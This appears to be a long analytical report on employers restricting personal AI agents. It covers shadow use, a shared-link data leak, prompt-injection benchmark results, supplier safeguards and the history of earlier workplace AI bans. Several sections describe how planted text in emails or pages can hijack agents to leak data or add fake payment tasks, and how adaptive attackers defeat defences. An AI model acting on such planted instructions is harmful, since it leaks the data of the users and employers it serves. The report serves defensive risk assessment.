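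"Touched" could mean that an employee pasted a paragraph into Muse or that Muse had access to a whole mailbox. If one user is enough for a company to count, a tiny share of employees could account for the 39% of companies, and large companies would be much more likely to count than small ones. The figures could also be too low, because monitoring software on a work laptop would probably miss an employee who connected their mailbox from a private phone.

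The rapid growth is easier to believe than the exact percentages. Muse was also popular outside work. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks. Use at work kept growing after the disclosure of a security flaw, probably the one in the Mac app that the researcher Patrick Wardle made public on 21 September. That flaw let malware already on the computer take over a user's Muse session. Meta fixed it within a day, so people who kept using Muse weren't necessarily being reckless.

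Jazz's figures don't show how well bans work unless readers also know which companies had one. Many employers may not have had a rule about Muse yet, since six weeks is a short time to notice a new product, assess it and issue a policy.

The figure for Dots is even weaker evidence of disobedience. OpenAI launched Dots inside ChatGPT, which 85% of the companies had already approved, according to Lorica. An employee at one of those companies could reasonably have assumed that the approval covered Dots. In mid-November OpenAI turned Dots on by default for its Enterprise customers, so an employer that had approved the chatbot would then have had an agent as well, unless an administrator opted out.

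A rule that names products works poorly when there are such changes, as happened with Atlas. Mid Sweden University's exemption for standalone AI services works better, because a chatbot that gained direct access to files or internal systems would lose the exemption without a change to the rule.

### The leak of shared Muse conversations

On 18 October the security firm Claroc published research showing that strangers could find and open conversations that Muse users had shared. Muse let users create a link to a conversation, and anyone with the link could open it without logging in. Such links are normally hard to find because they contain an unguessable random code.

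Muse put both the code and the conversation's title in the domain name, the part of a web address that a computer has to look up before it can connect. Some commercial services keep searchable records of these lookups. Claroc searched one such database and found more than 6,800 addresses of shared pages without having to guess any of them, according to 林 (2026) in *Meta暫停Muse聊天分享，公開連結為何會被陌生人找到？* (roughly, "Meta pauses Muse chat sharing: why could strangers find public links?").

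Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. Most were mundane, but one was a revenue analysis marked for the chief executive only, and another was a calendar showing a year of holidays for dozens of employees at an American workplace. Claroc also found a job candidate's notes for a confidential call with an AI company. It had no evidence that anyone had misused the pages.

The firm had told Meta about the problem on 8 October. After the research came out, Meta paused the sharing feature while it reviewed the findings and considered changes to how people could discover the links. On 20 October Claroc tried 40 pages that had been open earlier in the month. None would load, but their titles remained in the lookup records. Meta gave no date for the feature's return.

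This was a data leak, not a prompt injection, because nobody planted text or tricked the agent. According to Meta's help pages, users must turn on sharing outside the account or approve it when Muse asks, so they had chosen to share these pages, though presumably not with strangers. An agent that resisted every injection would have leaked the same documents. Meta can prevent a repeat by changing how it builds the addresses.

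The leak gives some direct evidence of shadow use, meaning use without the employer's approval. None of the exposed content came from an official company rollout, according to Human Resources Director, so people had given Muse workplace documents through their own accounts. It isn't known whether their employers had forbidden this.

Personal agents can also expose private information at work. Heaton describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to report on his personal bank accounts in a private group chat. The agent posted the first monthly report, including his balance and savings, in a company channel with a similar name. Mac had connected the company's chat service to another of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections. After the post, he disconnected everything. An agent with access to a work mailbox could just as easily send company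 information to a private chat, again without an attacker.

### Blocking the connection

An employer can close the gap in a device ban by controlling which apps staff can connect to their work accounts. In Microsoft 365, administrators can block staff from connecting apps altogether, allow only apps from verified publishers that ask for low-risk permissions, or let staff decide. Heaton recommends the second option for most small firms, along with a form for asking a named person to approve other apps. In Google Workspace, administrators can restrict access to Gmail and Drive to apps they trust. This also cuts off untrusted apps that are already connected, so Heaton advises reviewing existing connections first.

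This block protects against prompt injection as thoroughly as a ban on installing agents, because both keep the agent out of the mailbox. It also lets the employer approve one agent and refuse another, an option that Kakao's notice, as reported, did not include.

The settings do not cover every connection. Columbus points out that no consent screen appears when an employee gives Muse an access key, so tools that only watch for consents will not show the connection. The employer has to check which keys its staff have created and what the connected service has logged. An agent that signs in with the employee's password also avoids the consent screen. For AI browsers, Rebholz suggests opening sensitive accounts only to approved and monitored devices. That would help here too, because the agent runs on its supplier's computer, which is not an approved device. Employers can also end an agent's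 sessions by revoking the user's login, as xAI's documentation describes for Grok Bot, but this locks out the employee as well.

Some suppliers have added their own controls. xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) announced access, network and audit controls in September, and Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* says companies can allow or block each connected app by policy. When Columbus examined Muse that month, users could see what their agent had done, but Columbus found no console for an IT department and no way to send the logs to a company's security systems. Users can also limit Muse to reading without writing, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), though this leaves the decision with the employee. Suppliers' company controls apply only to the company's own subscription. If an administrator turns off Dots in the company's ChatGPT,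 an employee's private account is unaffected, but the settings in the company's email service can stop both accounts from connecting to it.

None of the reports on the spread of Muse and Dots or on the October leak names an employer that has barred its staff from either product. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he does not trust Muse or Dots with his email because they "could be taken advantage of" or might go beyond his instructions. The first worry would include prompt injection, but Kovetz was describing a personal choice, not an employer's policy.

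Heaton argues against blocking everything because people would forward their work email to a private account. He offers no figures for this, and his firm sells reviews of companies' AI tools, but the danger is real. A private agent could read the forwarded messages, including any planted text, and the employer could no longer cut off its access. Heaton would rather welcome personal assistants, require approval before anyone connects one to a work account, and make staff check the original message before acting on an assistant's suggestions about payments. The payment rule is a sensible defence against the fake bank-details task because it works even if the agent has been fooled.

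### Whether staff obey bans

Surveys regularly find that many employees use AI tools without permission. The most relevant article, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026), reports that two thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools their employers had banned. Three days earlier, *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that two thirds of workers use unapproved tools. The two articles may describe the same survey, so they should not count as independent confirmation. The difference in wording also matters, because a tool can be unapproved without being banned if nobody has asked about it.

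Employers report similar problems. In a survey by the data security company Kiteworks, cited by Human Resources Director, 65% of organisations had discovered staff using unapproved AI tools with sensitive company data. Of those organisations, 31% found that the data included personal or personnel records. Employers may be missing other cases, especially if workers are getting better at hiding their AI use. Cawley (2026), in *Workers are increasingly looking for ways to hide their AI usage*, reported in November that more workers are trying to hide it.

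Approving a tool does not remove the risk to data either. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*, reports a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 47% of security leaders said sensitive data had been exposed through AI. BlackFog also found that companies could see little of what staff shared with AI tools, even approved ones. Kiteworks and BlackFog both sell products for the problems they measured, and the news accounts give little detail about how either company chose its respondents.

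Human Resources Director reported that an internal audit at the accounting network Plus More found staff using AI tools that were not registered with the company. An audit is better evidence than a survey in one respect, because it does not rely on staff admitting what they use. This is only one organisation, but it shows that a written policy was not enough there.

Measuring a ban's effect would require comparing similar workplaces with and without one, or the same workplace before and after, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison. If two thirds of staff use a banned tool, the ban has not stopped them, but it may still have reduced how often they use it or kept them from giving it their most sensitive files. Most of the surveys also cover AI tools in general. A stranger's email can hijack an agent only if the agent is connected to the mailbox, and someone who secretly asks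 a chatbot to improve a paragraph has not necessarily connected one.

Staff are also more tempted to break a ban on agents when the agents are useful. Columbus had Muse build a working app for tracking business deals from seven plain-language requests, and in a separate test Muse added a row to a live spreadsheet in nine seconds. But Lorica cites a nine-day experiment in which four agents monitored six websites and none caught much more than half of the new items. He still expects office workers to use personal agents widely in 2027, and thinks companies have a reason to provide good ones, if only to discourage staff from bringing their own.

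## How well agents now resist prompt injection, and what suppliers changed

In September 2026 Anthropic published tests in which attackers took over its computer-use agent in two of 2,800 attempts. A specially trained attacker succeeded more than half the time against a coding agent offered under the same model name. The technical reason for restricting agents is therefore weakening for some uses but not yet for others. Suppliers have also begun to limit the harm a hijacked agent can do.

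### Rates for browser, computer-use and coding agents

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives separate prompt injection results for agents that browse the web, agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and agents that write code. Anthropic built the browser test, and Gray Swan, an outside security firm, supplied the automated attacker for the other two tests.

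| Agent and test | Attempts per scenario | Could the attacker adapt? | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | No; the attacks came from tests on an older model | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | Yes, directly against the test scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
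| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | Only beforehand, by training on the same scenarios against older models | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 | Beforehand, with longer training on more varied attacks | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |

The safeguards in the last column are mainly filters that check what the agent reads before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November, so these figures are recent but are not for its newest model.

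Browser agents resist prompt injection much better than they did a year ago. In Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguards on. Anthropic still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". VentureBeat reports that by May 2026 the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5% with safeguards and 31.5% without them. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

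These percentages come from different tests and do not form a single trend. The attack success rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards in the earlier test, compared with 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8, most likely because the later attacks were better. Calling prompt injection "solved" also overstates the results. In the September test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios with safeguards off. None succeeded with auto mode on, but the attackers had prepared their attacks on an older model and could not revise them after auto mode blocked them. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%.

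The improvement in computer use is larger, and it is stronger evidence because the attacker could adapt. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic probably used sets of the same size in February and September. In September the attacker succeeded in only two scenarios, though 14 is still a very small number to test. On a separate set of attacks, described below, 4.1% of computer-use attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts.

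The coding results are the worst, partly because of another safety feature. Anthropic runs a filter meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking. When the filter detects something suspicious, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on a response from Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

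That is a good result for the new model, but not a conclusive one, because the filter determined which attacks reached it and may have sent those that looked most like hacking to Opus 4.8. Whether the new model itself is more resistant matters little to an employer. A company that approved Fable 5.1 for its resistance would often get answers from the older model, so approving a model by name does not guarantee the resistance measured in its tests.

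### How other suppliers compare

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark for comparing different companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and companies that make the models helped develop it. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that people submitted to public competitions, covering 37 scenarios with harms such as data theft, data destruction and unintended payments. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models. The attacks are fixed and are not adapted to the model being tested.

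Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Anthropic published this comparison itself and left out models that the competitions had targeted, since attackers had tailored attacks to them. Claude ran without its injection safeguards, while the other models ran through their public services, which may have had safeguards of their own.

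Even with this caveat, the gap is wide enough to affect workplace rules. OpenClaw users choose their own model, so two employees with the same program could face very different risks. An employer that cannot check which model staff have connected has a sound technical reason to ban OpenClaw, even if the best available model resists nearly every attack.

OpenAI usually publishes a robustness score, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the October score, which means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded 0.01% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August success rates for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.77% for indirect attacks and about 0.05% for direct ones. If the two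 tests are comparable, the indirect rate fell by less than one percentage point between those models.

OpenAI's August figures are averages across its test environments, so they cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's separate rates. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained by rewarding it for successful attacks. This test is harder than the one OpenAI reported in April for GPT-5.5. According to VentureBeat, the April test covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services.

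Security vendors also run tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and uses software to check whether the attack achieved its aim. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells assessments of AI suppliers, so it benefits from finding weaknesses. But if its claim is right, other tests had recorded no successful attacks on a model that could be hijacked.

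### What the "11%" figure measured

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review of 100 agents published in June 2026, scored each agent on how many ways an attacker could reach it, how much damage it could do and how strong its defences were. It found that 11% had many ways in and strong defences to match. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) claims in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The figure does not measure resistance, because an agent with very few ways in would fall outside the 11% however safe it was.

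Tech Times calls the review independent, but it is on the website of Adversa AI, a security vendor. Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks* shows the method for one agent. Adversa AI scores each route of attack from 0 to 4 based on how the product is built, and applies a penalty if researchers or the supplier have documented an attack. The scores come from a file of existing research, which suggests that Adversa AI did not test the agent live with hostile documents.

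The review is more useful as a guide to possible damage. It ranked coding and computer-use agents as the riskiest because they read untrusted material and have broad access to the systems they work on. This is compatible with the low rate of successful attacks on computer use in Anthropic's test, since an agent that is difficult to hijack can still do great harm when someone succeeds.

### Why passing a fixed test can mislead

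Attackers can study a defence before they choose their attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

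A defence can fail in this way because it may have learned to recognise known attacks but not to ignore instructions from strangers in general. For example, an attacker who can see that a filter blocks a familiar phrase will try another, whereas a fixed test doesn't include attacks adapted to the filter.

Anthropic's coding results show the same effect. In February, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding test failed. In September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the newer Opus 5 without safeguards. The attacker had improved, and the models had probably not become worse at resisting injection. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.3% on the coding part of the fixed benchmark does not show how well such an attacker would do against that model.

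Training can still help against an adaptive attacker. SecurityWeek describes a Google DeepMind test in which an attacker repeatedly wrote candidate injections, tried them on the model and kept the promising ones. In an email scenario, the attacker succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Few employers would accept even the lower rate in an agent connected to a mailbox.

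Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, because a real attacker does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is more convincing for agents that companies build for themselves than for popular browser agents. Anyone can subscribe to a popular browser agent and practise on their own account without alerting the eventual target. The attacker would still have to guess what the victim had connected and asked for, though common requests such as "summarise my inbox" are easy to guess.

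### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

If each hostile document independently has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent, an agent that reads 100 of them has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of resisting them all. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is therefore about 63%.

| Success rate per hostile document | After 10 documents | After 100 documents | After 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
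| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An attack success rate applies only to hostile documents, and most email is harmless. If one email in 10,000 contained an injection, agents would encounter 100 injections in a million emails. A large company whose agents read 50,000 emails a day would reach that number in 20 days, while one employee with an ordinary inbox might never reach it. The same success rate can therefore be acceptable for a small pilot but too high for a company-wide rollout.

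In practice the attempts are not independent. With a 17.8% chance of success each time, 200 independent attempts in the February computer-use test would have broken into every scenario, but they failed in about a fifth. Some combinations of task and attack almost always fail and others often work, so repeating a failed attack adds less risk than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure adds more risk than it predicts, because the chance of success rises with every attempt.

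The outcomes of attacks on many people at once are also linked. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If all the agents use the same model and settings, the email may fail everywhere or succeed in a large share of them. A successful attack is therefore less likely than the formula suggests, but much more damaging when it happens. This also differs from human error. Companies accept that some employees will fall for phishing, but employees do not all share the same weakness at the same time.

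A security team may reject an agent even if very few attacks on it succeed. The harm from a successful attack can range from a wrongly labelled email to a leaked customer database, which could cost more than the agent ever saves. The team also knows only the share of attacks that succeeded in the supplier's test, not the share that would succeed in its own workplace, and either can change when the supplier updates the model or an attacker finds a better method. No test result can guarantee safety, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that prompt injection may remain a problem.

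### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A supplier can instead assume that some injections will succeed, and restrict the agent's access to private data or its ability to send data out. In 2026 Meta, NVIDIA, the OpenClaw project and OpenAI each did some of this, with different drawbacks for the user.

Meta published its design for Muse on the day of the launch. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that the team designed the system "to assume the agent may be under attack". Within each user's virtual machine, the agent works in a closed-off cell with its tools and the user's working files. The real passwords and access tokens stay outside the cell, where the agent cannot see them. Separate models check requests and responses for signs of injection, and everything the agent sends out goes through a component called the Sentinel, which the agent cannot override.

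In the purchasing example, the hidden sentence could not make Muse reveal the mailbox password, because Muse never has it. But Muse can still use the mailbox, so it could try to forward the price list through the connection the employee approved. The Sentinel would have to distinguish that message from legitimate ones, and sending a document to a new supplier is a normal part of the job. A check strict enough to stop every such theft would also hold up legitimate work. Sheasha accepts that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta evidently does not consider the problem solved, since it offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful injection that affects one user.

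The design protects passwords and Meta's own systems better than it protects the contents of a connected mailbox. It also could not prevent failures elsewhere in the product, such as the searchable links to shared conversations.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw puts a similar enclosure around OpenClaw but leaves more decisions to the operator. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), a policy file sets which folders the agent can use and which internet hosts it can contact. The software blocks requests to any other host and asks the operator whether to allow them. Approval lasts only for that session, and a permanent change requires editing the file and repeating the set-up.

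This stops an injection from sending data to an unknown server, unless the operator approves the request without reading it. Data can still leave through a permitted host. The default list includes GitHub and the messaging service Telegram, where an attacker can open an account. It also includes ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, so the agent can still download a malicious add-on.

The user gives up free use of the web, since each unfamiliar site needs approval. Outlook is available only in the most permissive of NemoClaw's three settings, so under the default setting the purchasing assistant could not open the Outlook mailbox or leak its contents. The permissive setting would let the assistant do the job, but the hidden sentence could again cause it to send out private data.

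The OpenClaw project has worked mainly on ordinary software flaws. *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger's post on the project's website, covers 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The project published 535 as real and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, 14 were real. Steinberger writes that new reports have dropped significantly, which matters to employers waiting for a quiet period before lifting a ban.

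The maintainers also moved functions out of the core program into optional plugins, leaving less code to attack. OpenClaw now refers to passwords indirectly, which keeps them out of prompts and logs. Users can run it through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose Guardian feature checks each action. Steinberger concedes that some of the changes took features away from ordinary users, mostly to counter threats that arise only when several people share an agent.

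The project's central rule is one trusted person per agent. Anyone who can give the agent orders can use all its tools, so Steinberger advises companies to separate agents and passwords wherever the level of trust changes, and to turn on the sandbox. This is sensible advice about colleagues, but it does not cover the stranger in the purchasing example, who has no access to the agent and only emails its trusted user. In the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access. That makes the paper a poor test of the default settings, but an employee who installs OpenClaw alone can do the same, perhaps without the employer ever knowing.

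In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who are especially likely targets, such as executives. It turns off some tools and limits web browsing to cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds. Because ChatGPT makes no live request to an outside website, planted text cannot make it send out data, such as a price list, inside a web address. This protection works even if the model fails to recognise the attack.

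In Lockdown Mode, planted text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and data could still leak through any connected app that an administrator leaves on. Lockdown Mode also limits what users can do more than the other three changes. ChatGPT cannot see a page that changed this morning, book a flight or fill in a form on a live site. A company that turned on Lockdown Mode for all staff would be approving ChatGPT mostly as a chatbot, which many employers that ban agents already allow.

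### Attacks outside the laboratory

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This is evidence of intent and investment, but not of successful thefts. The phishing emails that tried to add a fake bank-details task to an assistant's summary are more direct evidence, because attackers had sent them.

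Other frequently cited cases need more careful interpretation. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a single email to extract confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. It showed that the attack could work on a major workplace product, but researchers found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025 and said no customers had been affected. Tech Times also mentions an AI agent that broke into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries, but the attacker was using that agent as a tool, so the case does not show that anyone hijacked a company's own agent. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach from prompt injection costs $5.89 million, but this figure does not measure how often such breaches happen.

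In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the largest recent theft involving a hijacked AI tool. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the takeover of an AI tool, which The Jerusalem Post said was one of Binance's own. It is not known whether the hackers controlled the tool through prompt injection, a stolen login or an ordinary software flaw. Better resistance to injection would have helped only in the first case, but tighter limits on what the tool could reach might have reduced the loss in all three.

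## How long earlier workplace AI bans lasted

Employers restricted AI tools long before OpenClaw existed. The bans whose endings are known lasted between four months and about three years, and most of them ended when the employer adopted the same kind of tool on acceptable terms. Employers usually imposed these bans because they feared that confidential data would reach a supplier. The bans are an imperfect guide to those on agents, because a supplier can agree by contract not to keep or reuse data, but that contract doesn't bind an outsider who plants instructions in an email.

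### Seven restrictions and their outcomes

| Restriction | Began | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools: ChatGPT | January 2023 | Effects on learning; safety and accuracy of answers | Reversed in May 2023, after four months; new limits on pupils in September 2026 |
| JPMorgan Chase: ChatGPT | February 2023 | Normal controls on outside software; later, keeping bank data out of model training | Approved in-house version in summer 2024, after about 18 months |
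| Goldman Sachs: ChatGPT | February 2023 | Unclear | Approved in-house version by June 2025, after 28 months at most |
| Samsung Electronics: outside generative AI | May 2023 | Security, after staff uploaded confidential material | Business versions allowed from June 2026, after 37 months |
| US House of Representatives: Microsoft Copilot | March 2024 | House data might reach unapproved cloud services | Adopted in September 2025, after about 18 months |
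| South Korean ministries and companies: DeepSeek | February 2025 | Data might leak to China | Unclear; 22 months so far if still in force |
| Microsoft: Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | The supplier would keep prompts and outputs | No report that it has ended |

The table has only seven cases, too few for a meaningful average, and it leaves out the many bans that were never reported. NBC San Diego's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI* cites a Cisco survey in which 27% of organisations had banned public generative AI tools at least temporarily.

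The lifting of a ban also gets less press coverage than its introduction. In May 2023, for example, Fortune (2023) reported that Apple had restricted some workers' use of ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for fear of leaks. A year later Apple announced that it would build OpenAI's models into its devices. As with Kakao and OpenClaw, that decision was about customers, and it does not show what happened to the restrictions on staff.

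The endings that make news are often large product launches, which suppliers are keen to publicise. If an employer just stopped enforcing its ban, there would be no record of the ending. The record therefore probably exaggerates how often a supplier's business version ends a ban.

### Bans that ended with a business version

The banks' bans began as routine software control. A person familiar with JPMorgan's restriction on ChatGPT said no specific incident had caused it, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023). Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023) reported that lenders including Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had banned it. Bank of America had added ChatGPT to a regular reminder about unauthorised apps, which also covered WhatsApp.

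JPMorgan later gave a more specific reason. In NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant*, Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, says of its data, "we don't want it being used to train the model". As a named executive, she is a better source than an anonymous one, but she was speaking in 2024, when the bank was launching a product that solved this problem. The two accounts are compatible, since a bank's normal controls exist partly to stop data leaving.

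The product, LLM Suite, is an in-house portal through which staff use outside companies' models, at first OpenAI's. More than 60,000 employees had access within weeks. JPMorganChase says the number reached 200,000 within eight months, partly because of employee demand. The bank had replaced its ban with conditional approval, and may well have kept the original block on the public ChatGPT website.

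Goldman Sachs took a similar route. Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that the bank's assistant gives staff access to several models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were reporting productivity figures for AI by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Wall Street's six largest banks cut 15,000 jobs*, but those figures do not show when staff could first use a chatbot.

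The House of Representatives also later adopted the product it had banned. Axios reported in March 2024 that the House's chief administrative officer had barred staff from using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, because it might leak data to cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025 the House announced that it would give Copilot to thousands of staff, with stronger data protections.

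Naver Webtoon, a South Korean comics company, is a smaller case but the clearest example of contract terms making the difference. In August 2025 it told staff not to use the free version of Google AI Studio, because Google could reuse what they typed as training data. The Asia Business Daily's *"Security Lockdown" as Hot as AI* reports that the company had already made the paid business version of Google's Gemini its official AI tool in May. Both tools came from Google and used the same technology, so the difference was in Google's terms for handling the data.

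### Samsung's three-year wait

Samsung's ban lasted much longer than contract terms alone can explain. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that the company announced the ban in a memo on 1 May 2023. One employee had reportedly pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to fix a database, and another had shared a whole meeting with it to produce minutes. Samsung soon said the ban was temporary but gave no end date.

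OpenAI had said the week before that it would stop using business subscribers' conversations for training by default. The hedge fund Citadel was negotiating a company-wide licence for ChatGPT in the same weeks that banks were banning it, according to NYSSCPA (2023), New York's society of accountants. So a large company could probably have got better terms in 2023. Samsung's consumer devices division did not let staff use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude until 12 June 2026.

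The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reports that Samsung wanted to let employees choose the tools that suit their work and to speed up the company's use of AI. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had recently called for faster adoption. The company had tested outside tools with about 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Samsung did not say that a security problem had been solved.

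In the meantime, staff had Samsung's own AI platform, Gauss. An in-house tool makes a ban easier to tolerate, so Gauss may have prolonged this one. JPMorgan's portal had the opposite effect because it gave staff access to the outside model itself. Chinese banks that build their own agents are closer to Samsung's position.

The contract terms still mattered. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), published on 21 June, emphasises data protection and control over users' access. The announcement is poor evidence of what persuaded Samsung, because OpenAI was advertising one of its largest sales and the buyer also supplies it with memory chips. The most reasonable reading of the dates is that business terms made it possible to lift the ban, and that Samsung lifted it once its management thought the company was losing too much without the tools.

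### When Anthropic changed its data terms

Companies can also restrict a model when its data terms become less protective, as Microsoft did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 on condition that it could keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which it said it needed to detect misuse. The rule overrode some business customers' existing contracts, under which Anthropic kept nothing, and allowed no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

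TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft restricted the model for staff while its legal and compliance teams reviewed how data was handled. Other outside models remained available. The restriction came within days of a change in the data terms, which makes this stronger evidence than the earlier cases that such terms can decide whether a company restricts a model. However, the reason for the restriction comes from reporters' sources, as Microsoft did not comment at the time.

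Microsoft's customers could still use Fable 5. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offered the model to businesses but left it off by default and included a notice about the 30-day rule (GitHub, 2026). Each business could then decide what to do about its own data, as Microsoft had.

It is hard to say how long the restriction mattered, because for more than half of its first month no Microsoft employee could have used Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers on 12 June to comply with a US export control order and restored access on 1 July with the retention rule unchanged, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026).

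Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement after less than three months. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company consulted more than 100 business customers, many of which had found retention difficult to accept. From September, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as a temporary arrangement until customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. It also lists Fable 5.2, released in November. Retention is still the default, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception.

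Microsoft could therefore have had the terms it reportedly wanted, but there is no report that it lifted the restriction. If it did, the case would fit the contract explanation almost perfectly; otherwise, something else was keeping the restriction in place.

Competition is one possible reason. Microsoft was also ending its staff's Claude Code licences on 30 June, reportedly to move them to its own coding tool (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*). If competition was the reason, better data terms would not reverse the decision.

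### Bans on DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot in January 2025 that quickly gained more than a million South Korean users. By 7 February, Hyundai, Samsung, LG Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix, four large banking groups and several ministries had blocked it. An industry official called the blocks "preemptive actions against potential data leaks to China" (Lee, 2025, *Conglomerates block access to DeepSeek amid security woes*). Industry officials expected the blocks to last until those fears were fully resolved.

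The science ministry set a similar condition but gave no test for when it would be met. An industry source in The Asia Business Daily's *From Korean IT Companies to AI Main Ministry* thought the bans might be eased in time, because companies had also discouraged ChatGPT at first and later allowed it. A business contract is less likely to help with DeepSeek, because its value would depend on whether the company could refuse a demand from the Chinese authorities, which is largely what employers doubt.

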